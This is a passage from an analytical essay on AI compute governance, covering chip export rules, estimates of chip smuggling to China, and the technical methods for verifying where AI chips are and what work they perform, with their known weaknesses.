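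The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who the data centre's customers are. It exempts buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States if the exporter reports the sale. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department added the five countries because it saw a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion there.

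Chips already abroad are harder to control. The rule covers later changes of use, even by an owner who had no part in the original sale. Data centres already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The US government cannot easily switch off a server in Malaysia, but it can block the operator's next order. That threat is serious only if the operator wants to keep up with new chips.

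Compliance depends mainly on paperwork. The operator must find out who ultimately owns each customer, and the exporter must find out who the operator's customers are. BIS (2026) describes the aim as matching controls on remote access to those on physical shipments, but the shipment controls have themselves been hard to enforce.

### How many chips leak

In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that smuggling did take place (Caro, 2026, *The question Nvidia was built not to ask*). The amount of smuggling is much less certain.

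Smugglers brought over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, according to a widely repeated estimate. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview with a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), includes this figure and equates it with one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026. Tavenner does not say who made the estimate. According to the interview, indictments and press investigations have exposed more than ten schemes, which set a minimum, and researchers then have to guess how much smuggling remains hidden. The true total is twice the known one if half of all smuggling is hidden, and ten times the known one if 90% is hidden.

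Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025. The median is 660,000, or roughly a third of China's computing power. The estimate comes from a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly picks a random value for each uncertain quantity from a plausible range and looks at the spread of totals. The evidence includes the indictment of several employees of the server maker Supermicro, whom prosecutors accuse of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. An H100-equivalent is the amount of computing one H100 provides, so a newer chip counts as more than one. The 450,000 chips and the 660,000 H100-equivalents may therefore describe about the same amount of hardware.

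*New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), gave an earlier and even vaguer estimate of 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips for 2024. As one check, the researchers searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The sellers' claimed stock totaled around 100,000 H100s, though the researchers considered these data "patchy and likely unreliable".

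Trade statistics provide evidence of chip smuggling that doesn't depend on anyone getting caught. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At about $35,000 per chip, server included, the $3.2 billion gap would buy about 90,000 chips. The gap isn't proof of smuggling, because customs offices sometimes classify the same goods differently. It makes a very low total for smuggled chips harder to believe, but it doesn't show whether the true number is nearer 300,000 or 1.6 million.

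Rented chips add to this. Grunewald thinks smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, put China's remote access at the equivalent of a million H100s in 2026 and forecast 2.8 million by the end of 2027. That forecast came out three weeks before the new rule.

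For export controls, the median estimate matters most, since losing a third of the effect still leaves two thirds. An arms agreement would be more sensitive to the uncertainty. Training a model with 10²⁶ operations in 100 days takes about 29,000 H100s, if they run at 40% of their top speed of about 10¹⁵ operations per second. The gap between Epoch AI's low and high estimates is about 45 times that number, so a verifier who started from these figures could not rule out dozens of undeclared training runs.

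### Locating a chip by timing a signal

A regulator could use several methods to locate a chip after its sale. The satellite positioning used in phones works badly for this because the signals are easy to fake and too weak to get through a data centre's walls, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains. The favoured alternative measures how long a message takes to travel to the chip and back.

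A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a message. The chip signs a reply with a secret key stored inside it, which shows which chip is answering. The server measures how long the round trip takes. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300,000 km in a second. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal took at most 5 milliseconds each way, so the chip is no more than 1,500 km from the server. Light in optical fibre travels at about two thirds of that speed, which lowers the limit to about 1,000 km.

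Slow processing or a roundabout cable can make a chip seem further away than it is, but nothing can make the signal travel faster than light. The reply time therefore gives a maximum distance, not a position. If a chip is supposed to be in Kuala Lumpur, with a trusted server nearby, a reply within 10 milliseconds rules out the Chinese island of Hainan, roughly 1,900 km away. A reply that takes more than about 13 milliseconds could have come from Hainan at the speed of light. Signals travel more slowly in fibre, so a verifier who assumed a fibre connection could still exclude Hainan for replies of up to about 19 milliseconds. A cautious verifier might not rely on that assumption, because radio links can carry signals at nearly the speed of light. Servers in several places would narrow the area further.

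*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), judges this method precise enough for export enforcement, though much less precise than satellite positioning. It proposes combining the method with a central register of chips, since a chip's position is of little use unless the regulator knows where the chip should be. The method also depends on nobody being able to copy the secret key out of the chip, because another device with the key could answer in the chip's place.

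In October 2026 CSET compared five kinds of check: physical inspections, inspections by video, chips sent in by mail, inventory software, and geolocation, which includes signal timing. Only physical inspection and signal timing met all four of its criteria, which were being verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Its researchers then simulated more than ten million scenarios to compare the costs of these two, and physical inspection did not find more diverted chips per dollar than signal timing in any of them. They recommend signal timing, with inspections as a supplement, particularly for following up suspicious results.

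CSET says the method gives investigators leads and makes smuggling more expensive, but that no one can know how much smuggling it would deter. It also says the method has serious limitations, some of which follow from how it works. A chip with no network connection sends no reply, which is suspicious but does not show where the chip is. Timing also cannot show who is using a chip or what it is computing, so a chip that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia would pass the test.

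### The Chip Security Act and the defence bill

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require some form of location checking for exported AI chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed it in March 2026 and called its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could of course do it. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) reports this, citing an interview in MIT Technology Review. Nvidia did not respond, and Foster concedes that the company never put anything in writing. But Transformer reports that Nvidia has said its chips can already gather the timing data, which makes it hard to argue that location checking cannot be done.

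The industry's worry about security deserves more attention, because a mechanism that reports on a chip gives attackers one more thing to exploit. Nvidia has said it wants no backdoors, kill switches or spyware in its products, and Hoefer argues in *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* that tracking would create new vulnerabilities and burden trusted American companies. Hoefer prefers closer vetting of customers and resellers, better monitoring of cloud services and diplomacy with allies. Supporters reply that the bill does not require a kill switch. Its text, quoted in CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, says it may not be read as requiring a mechanism that hinders the chip's functioning. This answers the fear of remote shutdown better than the fear of new flaws, which would depend on how each company builds its mechanism.

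The bill may also require less than either side suggests. In the version that a House committee passed in March 2026, signal timing is one of several options from which the Commerce Department would choose, and another is "periodic" on-site audits. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that an operator who knows when inspectors are coming can move the evidence first, so inspections should be random or at very short notice. Rehman acknowledges having no legal training, but nuclear inspectors follow the same principle. The bill also gives the department up to a year to impose the requirement, and chips sold before then would not be covered.

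Congress has included the measure in the annual defence bill for 2027, whose text a senior House Republican released on 8 December 2026. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) lists three chip measures in the bill. The first would give Congress power over exports of advanced chips, the second would require businesses to track their chips, and the third, the MATCH Act, would press allies to restrict more sales of chipmaking equipment to China. A former White House official told Shepardson and Freifeld that the bill would ban exports of Blackwell chips to China for 18 months and oblige the Commerce Department to require licences for remote access. The official also said that negotiators had softened the MATCH Act. The bill is not yet law, but the House could vote on it within days.

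### Finding a data centre nobody has declared

A location check works on chips that the maker knows about and the owner keeps connected. Finding a secret data centre requires other evidence, most obviously its electricity use. Sastry and colleagues' figure of 25 megawatts for 20,000 H100s works out at 1.25 kilowatts per chip, before cooling. At that rate, the 29,000 chips in the example above would draw about 36 megawatts, a substantial industrial load that needs its own substation.

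That makes the site noticeable to whoever runs the local grid. But all 450,000 chips in the smuggling estimate would draw only about 560 megawatts, or 0.05% of China's average electricity consumption, which is too small a share for national statistics to reveal. Records from individual substations might reveal them, but the state under suspicion controls those records. Electricity use is therefore strong evidence in domestic regulation, where the government can demand a utility's records, and much weaker evidence between rival states.

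Heat is harder to hide because nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, which has to leave the building. Satellites can photograph the fans and cooling towers and, with infrared cameras, detect warm roofs and warm water. But smelters also give off heat, an ordinary data centre looks much like one for AI, and a determined owner could build underground. Satellite images are most useful during construction, when a large site needs cranes, power lines and cooling equipment, and there are still months to act before training starts.

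Purchases are the most promising evidence, because the sellers are often in another country. A large site needs transformers, cooling plant, network equipment and, above all, chips, and each seller keeps records. The gap in the trade statistics for Malaysia pointed to a route without a search of any building. Bloomberg's reporting, as summarised by Epoch AI, also suggested that Megaspeed had tens of thousands fewer chips in its Malaysian data centres than it had imported from Nvidia. Nuclear inspectors also look for missing material by comparing purchases with what is on site. This comparison shows that something is missing, but it doesn't show where it went.

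None of the four is conclusive alone. A warm building with an unexplained substation would justify an inspection, or at least an inquiry, if its owner's supplier had also lost track of several thousand chips. But investigators first need a reason to look at that building, and ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the United States lacks the basic customer records that would provide one.

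### Training spread over many small sites

Controlling chips becomes harder if a developer doesn't need to keep them in one large building. In ordinary training, thousands of chips process different data at the same time and combine their corrections to the weights after every step. A model with 10 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, produces 20 gigabytes of corrections per step. An internet connection of one gigabit per second would take 160 seconds to send them, while the step may take only a few seconds. The chips would be idle nearly all the time, which is why developers keep them close together, on faster connections.

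Newer methods let each site train alone for a hundred steps or more, then share only the overall change to the weights, in compressed form. The American company Prime Intellect used such a method in late 2024 to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, across three continents on a trillion tokens (word fragments). Training takes about six operations per weight per token, so this run used about 6 × 10²² operations. One of the largest public runs since then, Covenant-72B in early 2026, trained 72 billion weights on about 1.1 trillion tokens. It used nearly 5 × 10²³ operations, about eight times as many as INTELLECT-1 but still only about 1/200 of 10²⁶.

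Large companies have gone much further with a few very large sites. Google trained its first Gemini Ultra model across several of its own data centres, but these were enormous buildings with dedicated connections, impossible to overlook. The important case for verification is a frontier run spread across many inconspicuous sites. No public run comes close to this, but a government that did it in secret would not publish it. A government would also have advantages over volunteers on the internet, such as identical chips and its own cables.

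Distributed training weakens the search for buildings far more than it weakens the tracking of chips. If a developer spread 29,000 H100s over sites of 1,000 each, each of the 29 sites would draw a little over a megawatt, no more than an ordinary factory, so satellite images and electricity records would be of little use in finding them. The developer would still have to acquire at least 29,000 chips, and probably more, because distributed training wastes some computing. It would also need staff at all 29 sites and data links between them. Distributed training therefore makes accurate sales records more valuable.

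### Whether controls hasten a rival supply chain

The most serious economic objection to export controls is that they give China a reason to make the chips it can no longer buy. Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for AI servers fell from roughly 95% in 2022 to 55% in 2025, while Chinese chipmakers' share reached 41%, according to *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling* (Mills, 2026). If the trend continues, the controls will have ended the dependence on American chips that made them possible.

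Market share is a poor measure of this, however, because when a government bans the best product, its competitors' share rises even if they make no more than before. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) instead compare output, multiplying the number of chips each company makes by their performance. By that measure, Huawei produces roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. They expect Huawei to improve substantially but not to catch up by 2030, because the controls restrict its most important means of growth. SemiAnalysis was more optimistic about Huawei's chip manufacturing, forecasting that SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, would soon have enough capacity to stop being the bottleneck.

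Data centres show a similar gap. Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world (Epoch AI, *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, November 2026). China has plenty of electricity, so the shortage is of chips, and Huawei's best chips also do less computing per unit of energy.

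Some evidence also suggests that China would be building its own chip industry anyway. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, found that the American decision to sell H200s did not appear to change China's effort to replace foreign chips, though it did help Chinese companies train frontier models in the short term. Beijing has itself held back imports. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November 2026 because China had not approved large-scale deliveries, according to a Reuters report that Crawford cites in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (2026). This suggests that Beijing is protecting its own chipmakers, which more American sales would probably not have prevented. The controls may still have convinced Beijing in 2022 that it needed its own industry, and evidence from 2026 cannot test that.

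Chinese developers seem to depend heavily on foreign chips. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to Nvidia chips abroad, according to unnamed sources in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026). Moonshot has reasons to exaggerate, and the new rule requires licences rather than banning access. Still, a delay of about six months per release is the kind of effect the controls are meant to have, and it suggests that Huawei's chips cannot yet fill the gap.

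A rival supply chain would make verification harder even while it remained small. Outsiders can estimate how many Nvidia chips China has because foreign companies design, make and ship them, and keep records. Outsiders have no such records for a processor that Huawei designs and SMIC makes for a Chinese data centre. Huawei's output is a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's and matters little to the balance of computing power, but a single frontier training run needs only a small part of Huawei's output. An agreement based on counting chips would therefore need inspectors inside Chinese factories as well as data centres, and American export controls do nothing to make Beijing more willing to admit them.

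## Checking what declared chips are used for

Suppose a company declares a cluster of 10,000 AI chips and reports that the cluster spent 90 days training one model and did nothing else. A verifier has to establish both that the training took place as reported and that the chips did not have enough time left over to train something else. A method can establish the first without providing any evidence of the second.

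### What cloud providers already record

If the company rents its chips, the cloud provider already holds some evidence of how they are used. For billing and maintenance, it records how many chips each customer uses and for how long, how the chips are connected, and how much power and network capacity they use. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, which surveys twenty ways of governing AI through hardware, rates these records as usable now. But each provider's records cover only its own business, so a customer can hide the size of a large job by splitting it between several providers. Training BLOOM, an open model from 2022, took about 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP, which could have been split into 58 jobs of 10²² FLOP each. A company that owns its chips has no cloud provider keeping these records.

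The same records can feed a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to tell AI training from other work. Ansari cites a test in which a classifier recognised training across ten model architectures with 95% accuracy, using data such as power consumption, network traffic and processor use. The users in that test were cooperative and had no reason to disguise their work. The figure therefore gives a fair idea of how often a provider would misjudge honest customers, but little idea of how well the classifier would detect training by dishonest ones.

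In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested whether a classifier could detect disguised training. The classifier uses nine readings that Nvidia chips report once a second, including power, temperature and memory use. They collected about 1,400 runs on nine types of chip. Over five rounds, they wrote programs to fool the classifier, then retrained it on those programs. Its overall accuracy was 98.2%. To test it on unfamiliar disguises, they left out their twenty families of disguise one at a time during training, then tested the classifier on the omitted family. Detection fell below 90% for five of the twenty, and to about 43% for the hardest.

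About 3% of the runs that were not training set off a false alarm. In a cluster of 10,000 chips, checked one at a time, that rate would produce about 300 false alarms in every round.

These results also assume that nobody can fake the readings, which reach the verifier through software that the chips' operator controls. A cloud provider monitoring a tenant can assume this because the tenant doesn't control the underlying system, but a government monitoring a rival's data centre would need tamper-resistant hardware to protect the readings.

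A classifier is useful for detecting when chips declared for answering customers' questions are training a model instead. The company in the example presents a more basic problem because its cluster has a declared training run, and a second, undeclared run would look much the same.

### Re-running part of the training

A finished model is weak evidence of how its developer made it. Training starts from random numbers, so two honest runs of the same procedure end with different weights. *SciCheck* (2026) points out that this leaves no single correct result to compare with. But a few steps of training give almost the same result each time if they start from the same saved copy of the weights and use the same data in the same order.

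In 2023, Yonadav Shavit used this idea to design a scheme for regulators, extending a 2021 method called proof-of-learning. In Ansari's summary, software built into the chips saves a copy of the current weights, called a checkpoint, at regular intervals and computes a hash of it, a short code that changes unpredictably if anything in the file changes. The verifier receives the hashes while the developer keeps the checkpoints. A hash reveals practically nothing about the weights, but it prevents the developer from substituting a different file later.

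After the run, the verifier picks some intervals at random. For each one, the developer supplies the checkpoint from the start of the interval, the data and the training code. A computer that both sides trust then repeats that stretch of training. The result should match the interval's final checkpoint, whose hash the verifier already has.

Choosing intervals at random lets the verifier re-run only a small share of the computation. Suppose the run has 10,000 intervals and the developer falsified 5% of them. If the verifier re-runs 60, it has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of catching at least one false interval. Those 60 intervals are 0.6% of the original computation, which a trusted cluster of 1,000 similar chips could repeat in five to six days. But a developer that falsified only one of the 10,000 intervals would have a 99.4% chance of escaping detection.

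A verifier has to accept results that match closely rather than exactly, because computers round numbers and the order in which they add them can change the total. For example, a machine that keeps four digits might have to add 1,000, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 1,000 + 0.4, it rounds the sum to 1,000, and adding the second 0.4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 1,001. AI chips keep more digits, but different models of chip add up long lists of numbers in different orders, and the small differences can grow over many training steps. A cheat might be able to hide an unauthorised change within the tolerance that the verifier has to allow.

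*Hawkeye* (2026) addresses this problem with a program that runs on an ordinary processor and reproduces, including rounding, what a particular type of AI chip would have produced. It covers matrix multiplication, the operation that makes up most of training, and it matched the chips in every test, on matrices of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers. The verifier needs to know only which type of chip did the original work. The tests fell far short of replaying an interval of frontier training, but they suggest that exact comparison is possible in principle.

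Developers already produce much of the data a verifier would need, for their own reasons. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes how one developer trained its models, reports that the developer regularly hashed the weights to confirm that parallel copies of the model stayed identical to the last bit. The checks are meant to catch faulty chips, and during one run the developer traced corrupted arithmetic to a single machine. The developer also saves checkpoints. It would still have to hand over the hashes during training.

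The computer for the re-run is harder to obtain. Baker and colleagues describe a small cluster for this purpose. The verifier would supply and guard the machines so that it can trust the results, and the developer's side would control everything that leaves the building so that only a verdict gets out. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, say shared infrastructure of this kind would be difficult to achieve. A developer might also pass a re-run with a fabricated history of training that never happened. Baker and colleagues think further tests could expose such histories, but they list those tests among the unsolved problems.

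### How much computing could go missing

Re-running establishes that the reported training was real. To show that the chips did nothing else, verifiers need what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting. The data centre keeps a register of all the work its chips do, and the verifier checks that the register is accurate. Together they work out whether the unexplained time or operations would be enough for a violation.

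Each of the 10,000 chips in the example can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second at full speed. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume that they achieve 40% of this. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds. The cluster then performs

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

If the verifier can measure this total to within 5%, about 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP could be missing from the declaration without anyone noticing. The table compares this amount with the compute needed for some things a developer might want to hide.

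| Hidden work | FLOP | Does the account rule it out? |
|---|---|---|
| A run at the threshold in the 2023 US order | 10²⁶ | Yes, it needs 64 times the remainder |
| A run at the EU's threshold | 10²⁵ | Yes, it needs more than 6 times the remainder |
| Further training of a 10²⁶ model, at 1% of its original compute | 10²⁴ | No |
| A run the size of Covenant-72B | About 5 × 10²³ | No, there is room for three |

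The account would therefore reveal a second frontier training run but not the fine-tuning of an existing frontier model. This is a serious gap, because fine-tuning, which adapts a model by training it a little more, typically takes less than 1% of the compute of the original training, according to a study that Ansari cites. A developer with a frontier model could use the remaining compute to teach it something the agreement forbids.

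The remainder also grows with the cluster. With 100,000 chips, a 5% error leaves 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, enough for a run above the EU's threshold. To keep the remainder below 10²⁴, the verifier would have to measure the total to within about 0.3%. Remainders from different sites also add up. A developer that could spread training over 65 clusters like the one in the example could hide a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. A verifier therefore has to set the permitted error for a whole country rather than for each data centre.

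The assumption of 40% matters as much as the measurement error. A dishonest engineer could get 45% out of the chips and declare 40%, which is plausible because an honest one may be unable to get more. The extra five points would provide 3.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than twice the remainder from the measurement error. Baker and colleagues want the verifier to estimate how fast the declared work should have run on that cluster and to ask questions if it took suspiciously long. They consider the modelling this requires an unsolved problem.

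An account is therefore only as reliable as the measurements behind it. The next table lists possible sources for these measurements, drawing mainly on Baker and colleagues and Ansari.

| Source | What it observes | What stays secret | Who must trust the maker | Most advanced version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meter or attestation in the AI chip | Operations performed, or the software, model and data used | Everything except a signed statement | Both sides must trust the chip's designer and factory | Attestation is on sale for cloud security, but there is no working meter built for governance |
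| Guarantee processor beside the chip | Instructions and data going to and from the chip | Everything except a certificate | Both sides must trust the added processor and its enclosure | Designs |
| Network tap | Traffic between chips, or in and out of the building | Potentially everything except hashes | Depends on the design, and one avoids any processor that both sides must trust | Designs |
| Power or current sensor | How electricity use varies over time | Weights and data, though a fast sensor may reveal something about the model's design | The verifier can supply the sensor, so the operator must be sure it does nothing else | Bench tests on single chips |

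### Meters and signatures from the chip itself

The best place to observe a chip's work is inside it. An H100 already has counters for operations, memory access and traffic, but Nvidia built them to help engineers find faults, and they can be manipulated through the chip's control software. A meter for governance would have to resist tampering by the chip's owner. Ansari describes one design that would spread 10,000 small security circuits across each chip. Each circuit would count down an allowance as the chip worked, and would block part of the chip when the allowance ran out, unless a regulator had renewed it. Each would need up to 40,000 transistors, so together they would use at most 400 million, or half a percent of the 80 billion in an H100. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose a blunter tamper-proof cap on the number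 of operations, though they concede that mechanisms like this are not ready to deploy.

A meter measures how much computation was done, and attestation can show what it was for. The H100 has a secret key, fixed at manufacture, that it can use to sign a statement about the software it is running. Baker and colleagues propose extending this to certificates showing that a given model came from given code and data, and a limited version already exists as open-source software. The certificates would have to cover everything the chips ran, since an operator could otherwise show the verifier only those for the declared run. According to Ansari, the protected mode used for these signatures did not yet work across many chips at once, although Nvidia had indicated that a later generation would support this.

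Above all, both sides would have to trust a chip that one of them may have designed. An American verifier would have to trust a signature from a Huawei chip, and a Chinese operator would have to trust that an Nvidia chip reported only what the agreement allowed. Ansari considers a flaw introduced during design or manufacturing the greater danger because it would be in every chip, whereas altering chips one at a time is slow even for a state with the best laboratories.

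Such security features also have a worrying track record. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in its own and AMD's versions of this technology in 2024. Engineers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after manufacture, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

### A second processor beside the chip

A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, puts a separate "guarantee processor" next to the AI chip and seals both in an enclosure that reacts to tampering, for instance by erasing the secret keys. The guarantee processor monitors the instructions and data going in and out of the chip. It can count operations, record hashes of the training data, and restrict which other chips the AI chip may work with. Because it doesn't have to run AI computations quickly, its designers can keep it simple and concentrate on security.

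*flex HEGs memo* (2024) predicted that the technology would check compliance on the spot and in private, removing the need for chip registries, location tracking or human inspectors. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues set out a more modest plan in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025). Ansari quotes them as saying that fully automatic checking is "unlikely to be feasible", partly because states would see it as a violation of their sovereignty, and that early versions may have to compromise on security.

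*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a simplest version in which the processor only signs a certificate that the owner has followed a rule, and the owner decides whether to show it to anyone. A government would accept that much more easily than a device that can switch its chips off. To address the problem of trusting the maker, the paper suggests that the designers publish the processor's full design and that each side scan randomly chosen units to confirm that the factory built what the design shows. Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. About 17 months later, still within that period, Ansari placed the technology in a category that by definition has no working prototypes.

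### Recording what goes in and out

A network tap copies the data passing through a cable. Taps between the chips of a cluster would be the more informative kind, because the chips in a training run constantly exchange corrections to the weights. A verifier could compare a sample of this traffic with what the declared run should have produced. Baker and colleagues note that the strongest versions would need redesigned hardware next to the chips.

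*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, by Cankaya and colleagues, proposes putting the taps at the edge of the data centre instead. A hidden model is of little use to its owner if neither the model nor its answers can leave the building unrecorded. The device would hash all data entering or leaving and send only the hashes to the verifier, while the operator stored the data. The verifier would later pick some hashes at random, and the operator would have to produce the matching data in a secure facility and show which declared work it came from. If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 random challenges have a 96% chance of finding at least one, regardless of total traffic.

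The most original part of the design is that neither side has to trust the other's processor. Optical splitters, pieces of glass that divide a beam of light, give each side its own copy of the signal, so the operator can see every bit the verifier receives and confirm that it contains only hashes. The device also rewrites the parts of each message that carry no content and changes its timing, because an operator could use either to smuggle information out.

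Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. The device would still depend on guards or cameras, since somebody could carry a disk out of the building. The operator could also use a hidden model inside the building, for example to do research, as long as the results that leave can pass as declared work.

Another option is to limit traffic rather than record it. Scher and Thiergart give the example of groups of 128 chips with fast connections within the group and very slow ones to the outside. Each group could still answer users' questions, because text needs only a few bytes per word, but it could not efficiently take part in a large training run, whose chips have to exchange far more data. This works for data centres that have promised not to train at all, and inspectors could check the cables without seeing any code.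 But newer methods for training across distant sites are steadily making this limit less effective.

### Measuring electricity

A sensor on a power cable is the easiest instrument for a verifier to own and the hardest for an operator to fool through software. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (September 2026), Gargiulo and Kulp reported a working version on a laboratory bench. They clamped a current sensor around the supply cable of one H200 and recorded 930 five-second samples, covering 17 language models and 25 other kinds of computing. A classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including for models that were not in its training data. Training is recognizable mainly because the chip's power draw drops briefly when it updates the weights.

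Gargiulo and Kulp then tried four ways of disguising training as inference, testing the classifier on each disguise after it had learned from examples of the other three. It caught at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises. Under the fourth it caught between 48% and 88%, which rose to at least 98% when they added a rule to detect the dip in power. The disguises also slowed training by between 28% and 69%. Taking 256 times fewer readings per second hardly affected the results. This may help with secrecy, because other researchers have used fast measurements of this kind to work out the design of a neural network, and a slower sensor should reveal less.

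In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) has the verifier record the permitted work on the operator's own chip and treat anything different as suspicious, rather than learn what forbidden work looks like. On an H200 with a small model, this caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary use, typically within three seconds, with one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour, so a verifier would have to combine readings from many chips before acting on them. The method is weakest at the original recording, because if the operator slips some training into it, the monitor can later miss hidden training with no sign that anything is wrong. Testing the monitor with known training exposes only some of these failures.

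A power meter at the entrance to the building would avoid the expense and intrusion of sensors on every chip. In most large training runs, thousands of chips compute together and then pause about once a second to exchange corrections, so the power draw of the whole site rises and falls in the same rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, developed a way to follow this rhythm even as it drifts. With two readings a second, their method detected at least 96% of undisguised runs, at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

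Only one of the eight disguises tested worked, hiding training in up to 73% of five-minute observations. Over a full day, the method still caught at least 87% of the runs that used it, and in small experiments the disguise made training take roughly two to four times as much compute. All the power data came from a simulation, so we don't yet know how well the method works in a real data centre, where other machinery may have its own patterns of power use.

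These three studies test whether chips are training when they should be doing something else. None tests whether a verifier could notice a second training run alongside a declared one, and the company in the example might be hiding such a run. To detect it, the verifier needs to know how much computing the chips did, and electricity use is a poor measure of that.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, show why. An operation has no fixed cost in energy. On an A100, an older Nvidia chip, it ranged from 0.8 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mostly on how many digits the numbers had and partly on the numbers themselves. An operator can do the declared work cheaply, let the verifier suppose that it was expensive, and spend the difference on something else. The most that energy alone allows is

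hidden operations = (declared operations × uncertainty in the cost of each + uncertainty in idle energy) ÷ cost of a hidden operation.

Even when the verifier has confirmed the number format of the declared work, each declared operation may have used anywhere from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules, while a hidden one can use as little as 0.51. The uncertainty about each declared operation's energy use is therefore large enough to hide about two other operations. Hidden work is also limited by the time that the declared work leaves free.

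Taking both limits together, an operator could hide at most 1.16 times the work the machine could do in the period at full speed. The figure can exceed 1 because operations on shorter numbers run faster. It drops to 0.66 if the hidden work uses the 16-bit numbers usual in training. A real operator may not reach these upper bounds, but Kimpson and colleagues ran an actual schedule that hid 0.41 times the full-speed amount.

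At full speed, the 10,000 chips in the example could perform 7.8 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days. If the A100 results carried over, the bound of 0.41 would be 3.2 × 10²⁵ operations, as much as the whole declared run and twenty times the remainder in the account. Kimpson and colleagues could lower the bound to 0.059 only by assuming that the verifier re-runs the declared work and knows the chips' clock speeds, and that the hidden work resembles one of two cases they had measured. No method for checking clock speeds independently is ready for use. Even 0.059 of capacity is 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about three times what a 5% error would leave. Kimpson and colleagues measured single chips and offer no figure for a whole facility, so this is only a guide to the size of the problem. Still, a verifier could not achieve the 5% error in the example with power meters alone.

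### How soon the methods could be ready

Ansari graded the twenty mechanisms in April 2026 on a four-step scale from deployable now to speculative. Those governments could use now are mostly administrative or coarse, such as cloud records, export controls, physical inspection and ordinary power metering. A treaty would most need on-chip metering, cryptographic proof of training and hardware that enforces a limit, which are among the least mature. Ansari cites an earlier study's estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop such hardware, and that enough of it would take 4 more years to reach data centres. If work began now, the rollout would finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

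Governments can insist on such features only while a few firms make nearly all advanced chips, and Ansari warns that this period may end before the features are in place. The forecast that Huawei will not catch up with Nvidia extends only to 2030.

Baker and colleagues sound much more hopeful. After 18 interviews with experts, they outlined a plausible way around every obstacle they had identified. But these remedies are often designs that nobody has yet built or tried to defeat, and Baker and colleagues expect that states will probably be able to evade the technical methods until research has made substantial progress. They found no reason why verification must fail, which is compatible with Ansari's finding that little of the necessary equipment exists.

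When Ansari wrote, nobody had systematically tested workload classifiers against deliberate disguise. Rahman and Tajdari did so two months later, and the bench tests with current sensors followed in the autumn. The UK AI Security Institute's trial with Anthropic had already demonstrated a simple form of confidential testing on real hardware, though for evaluations rather than training.

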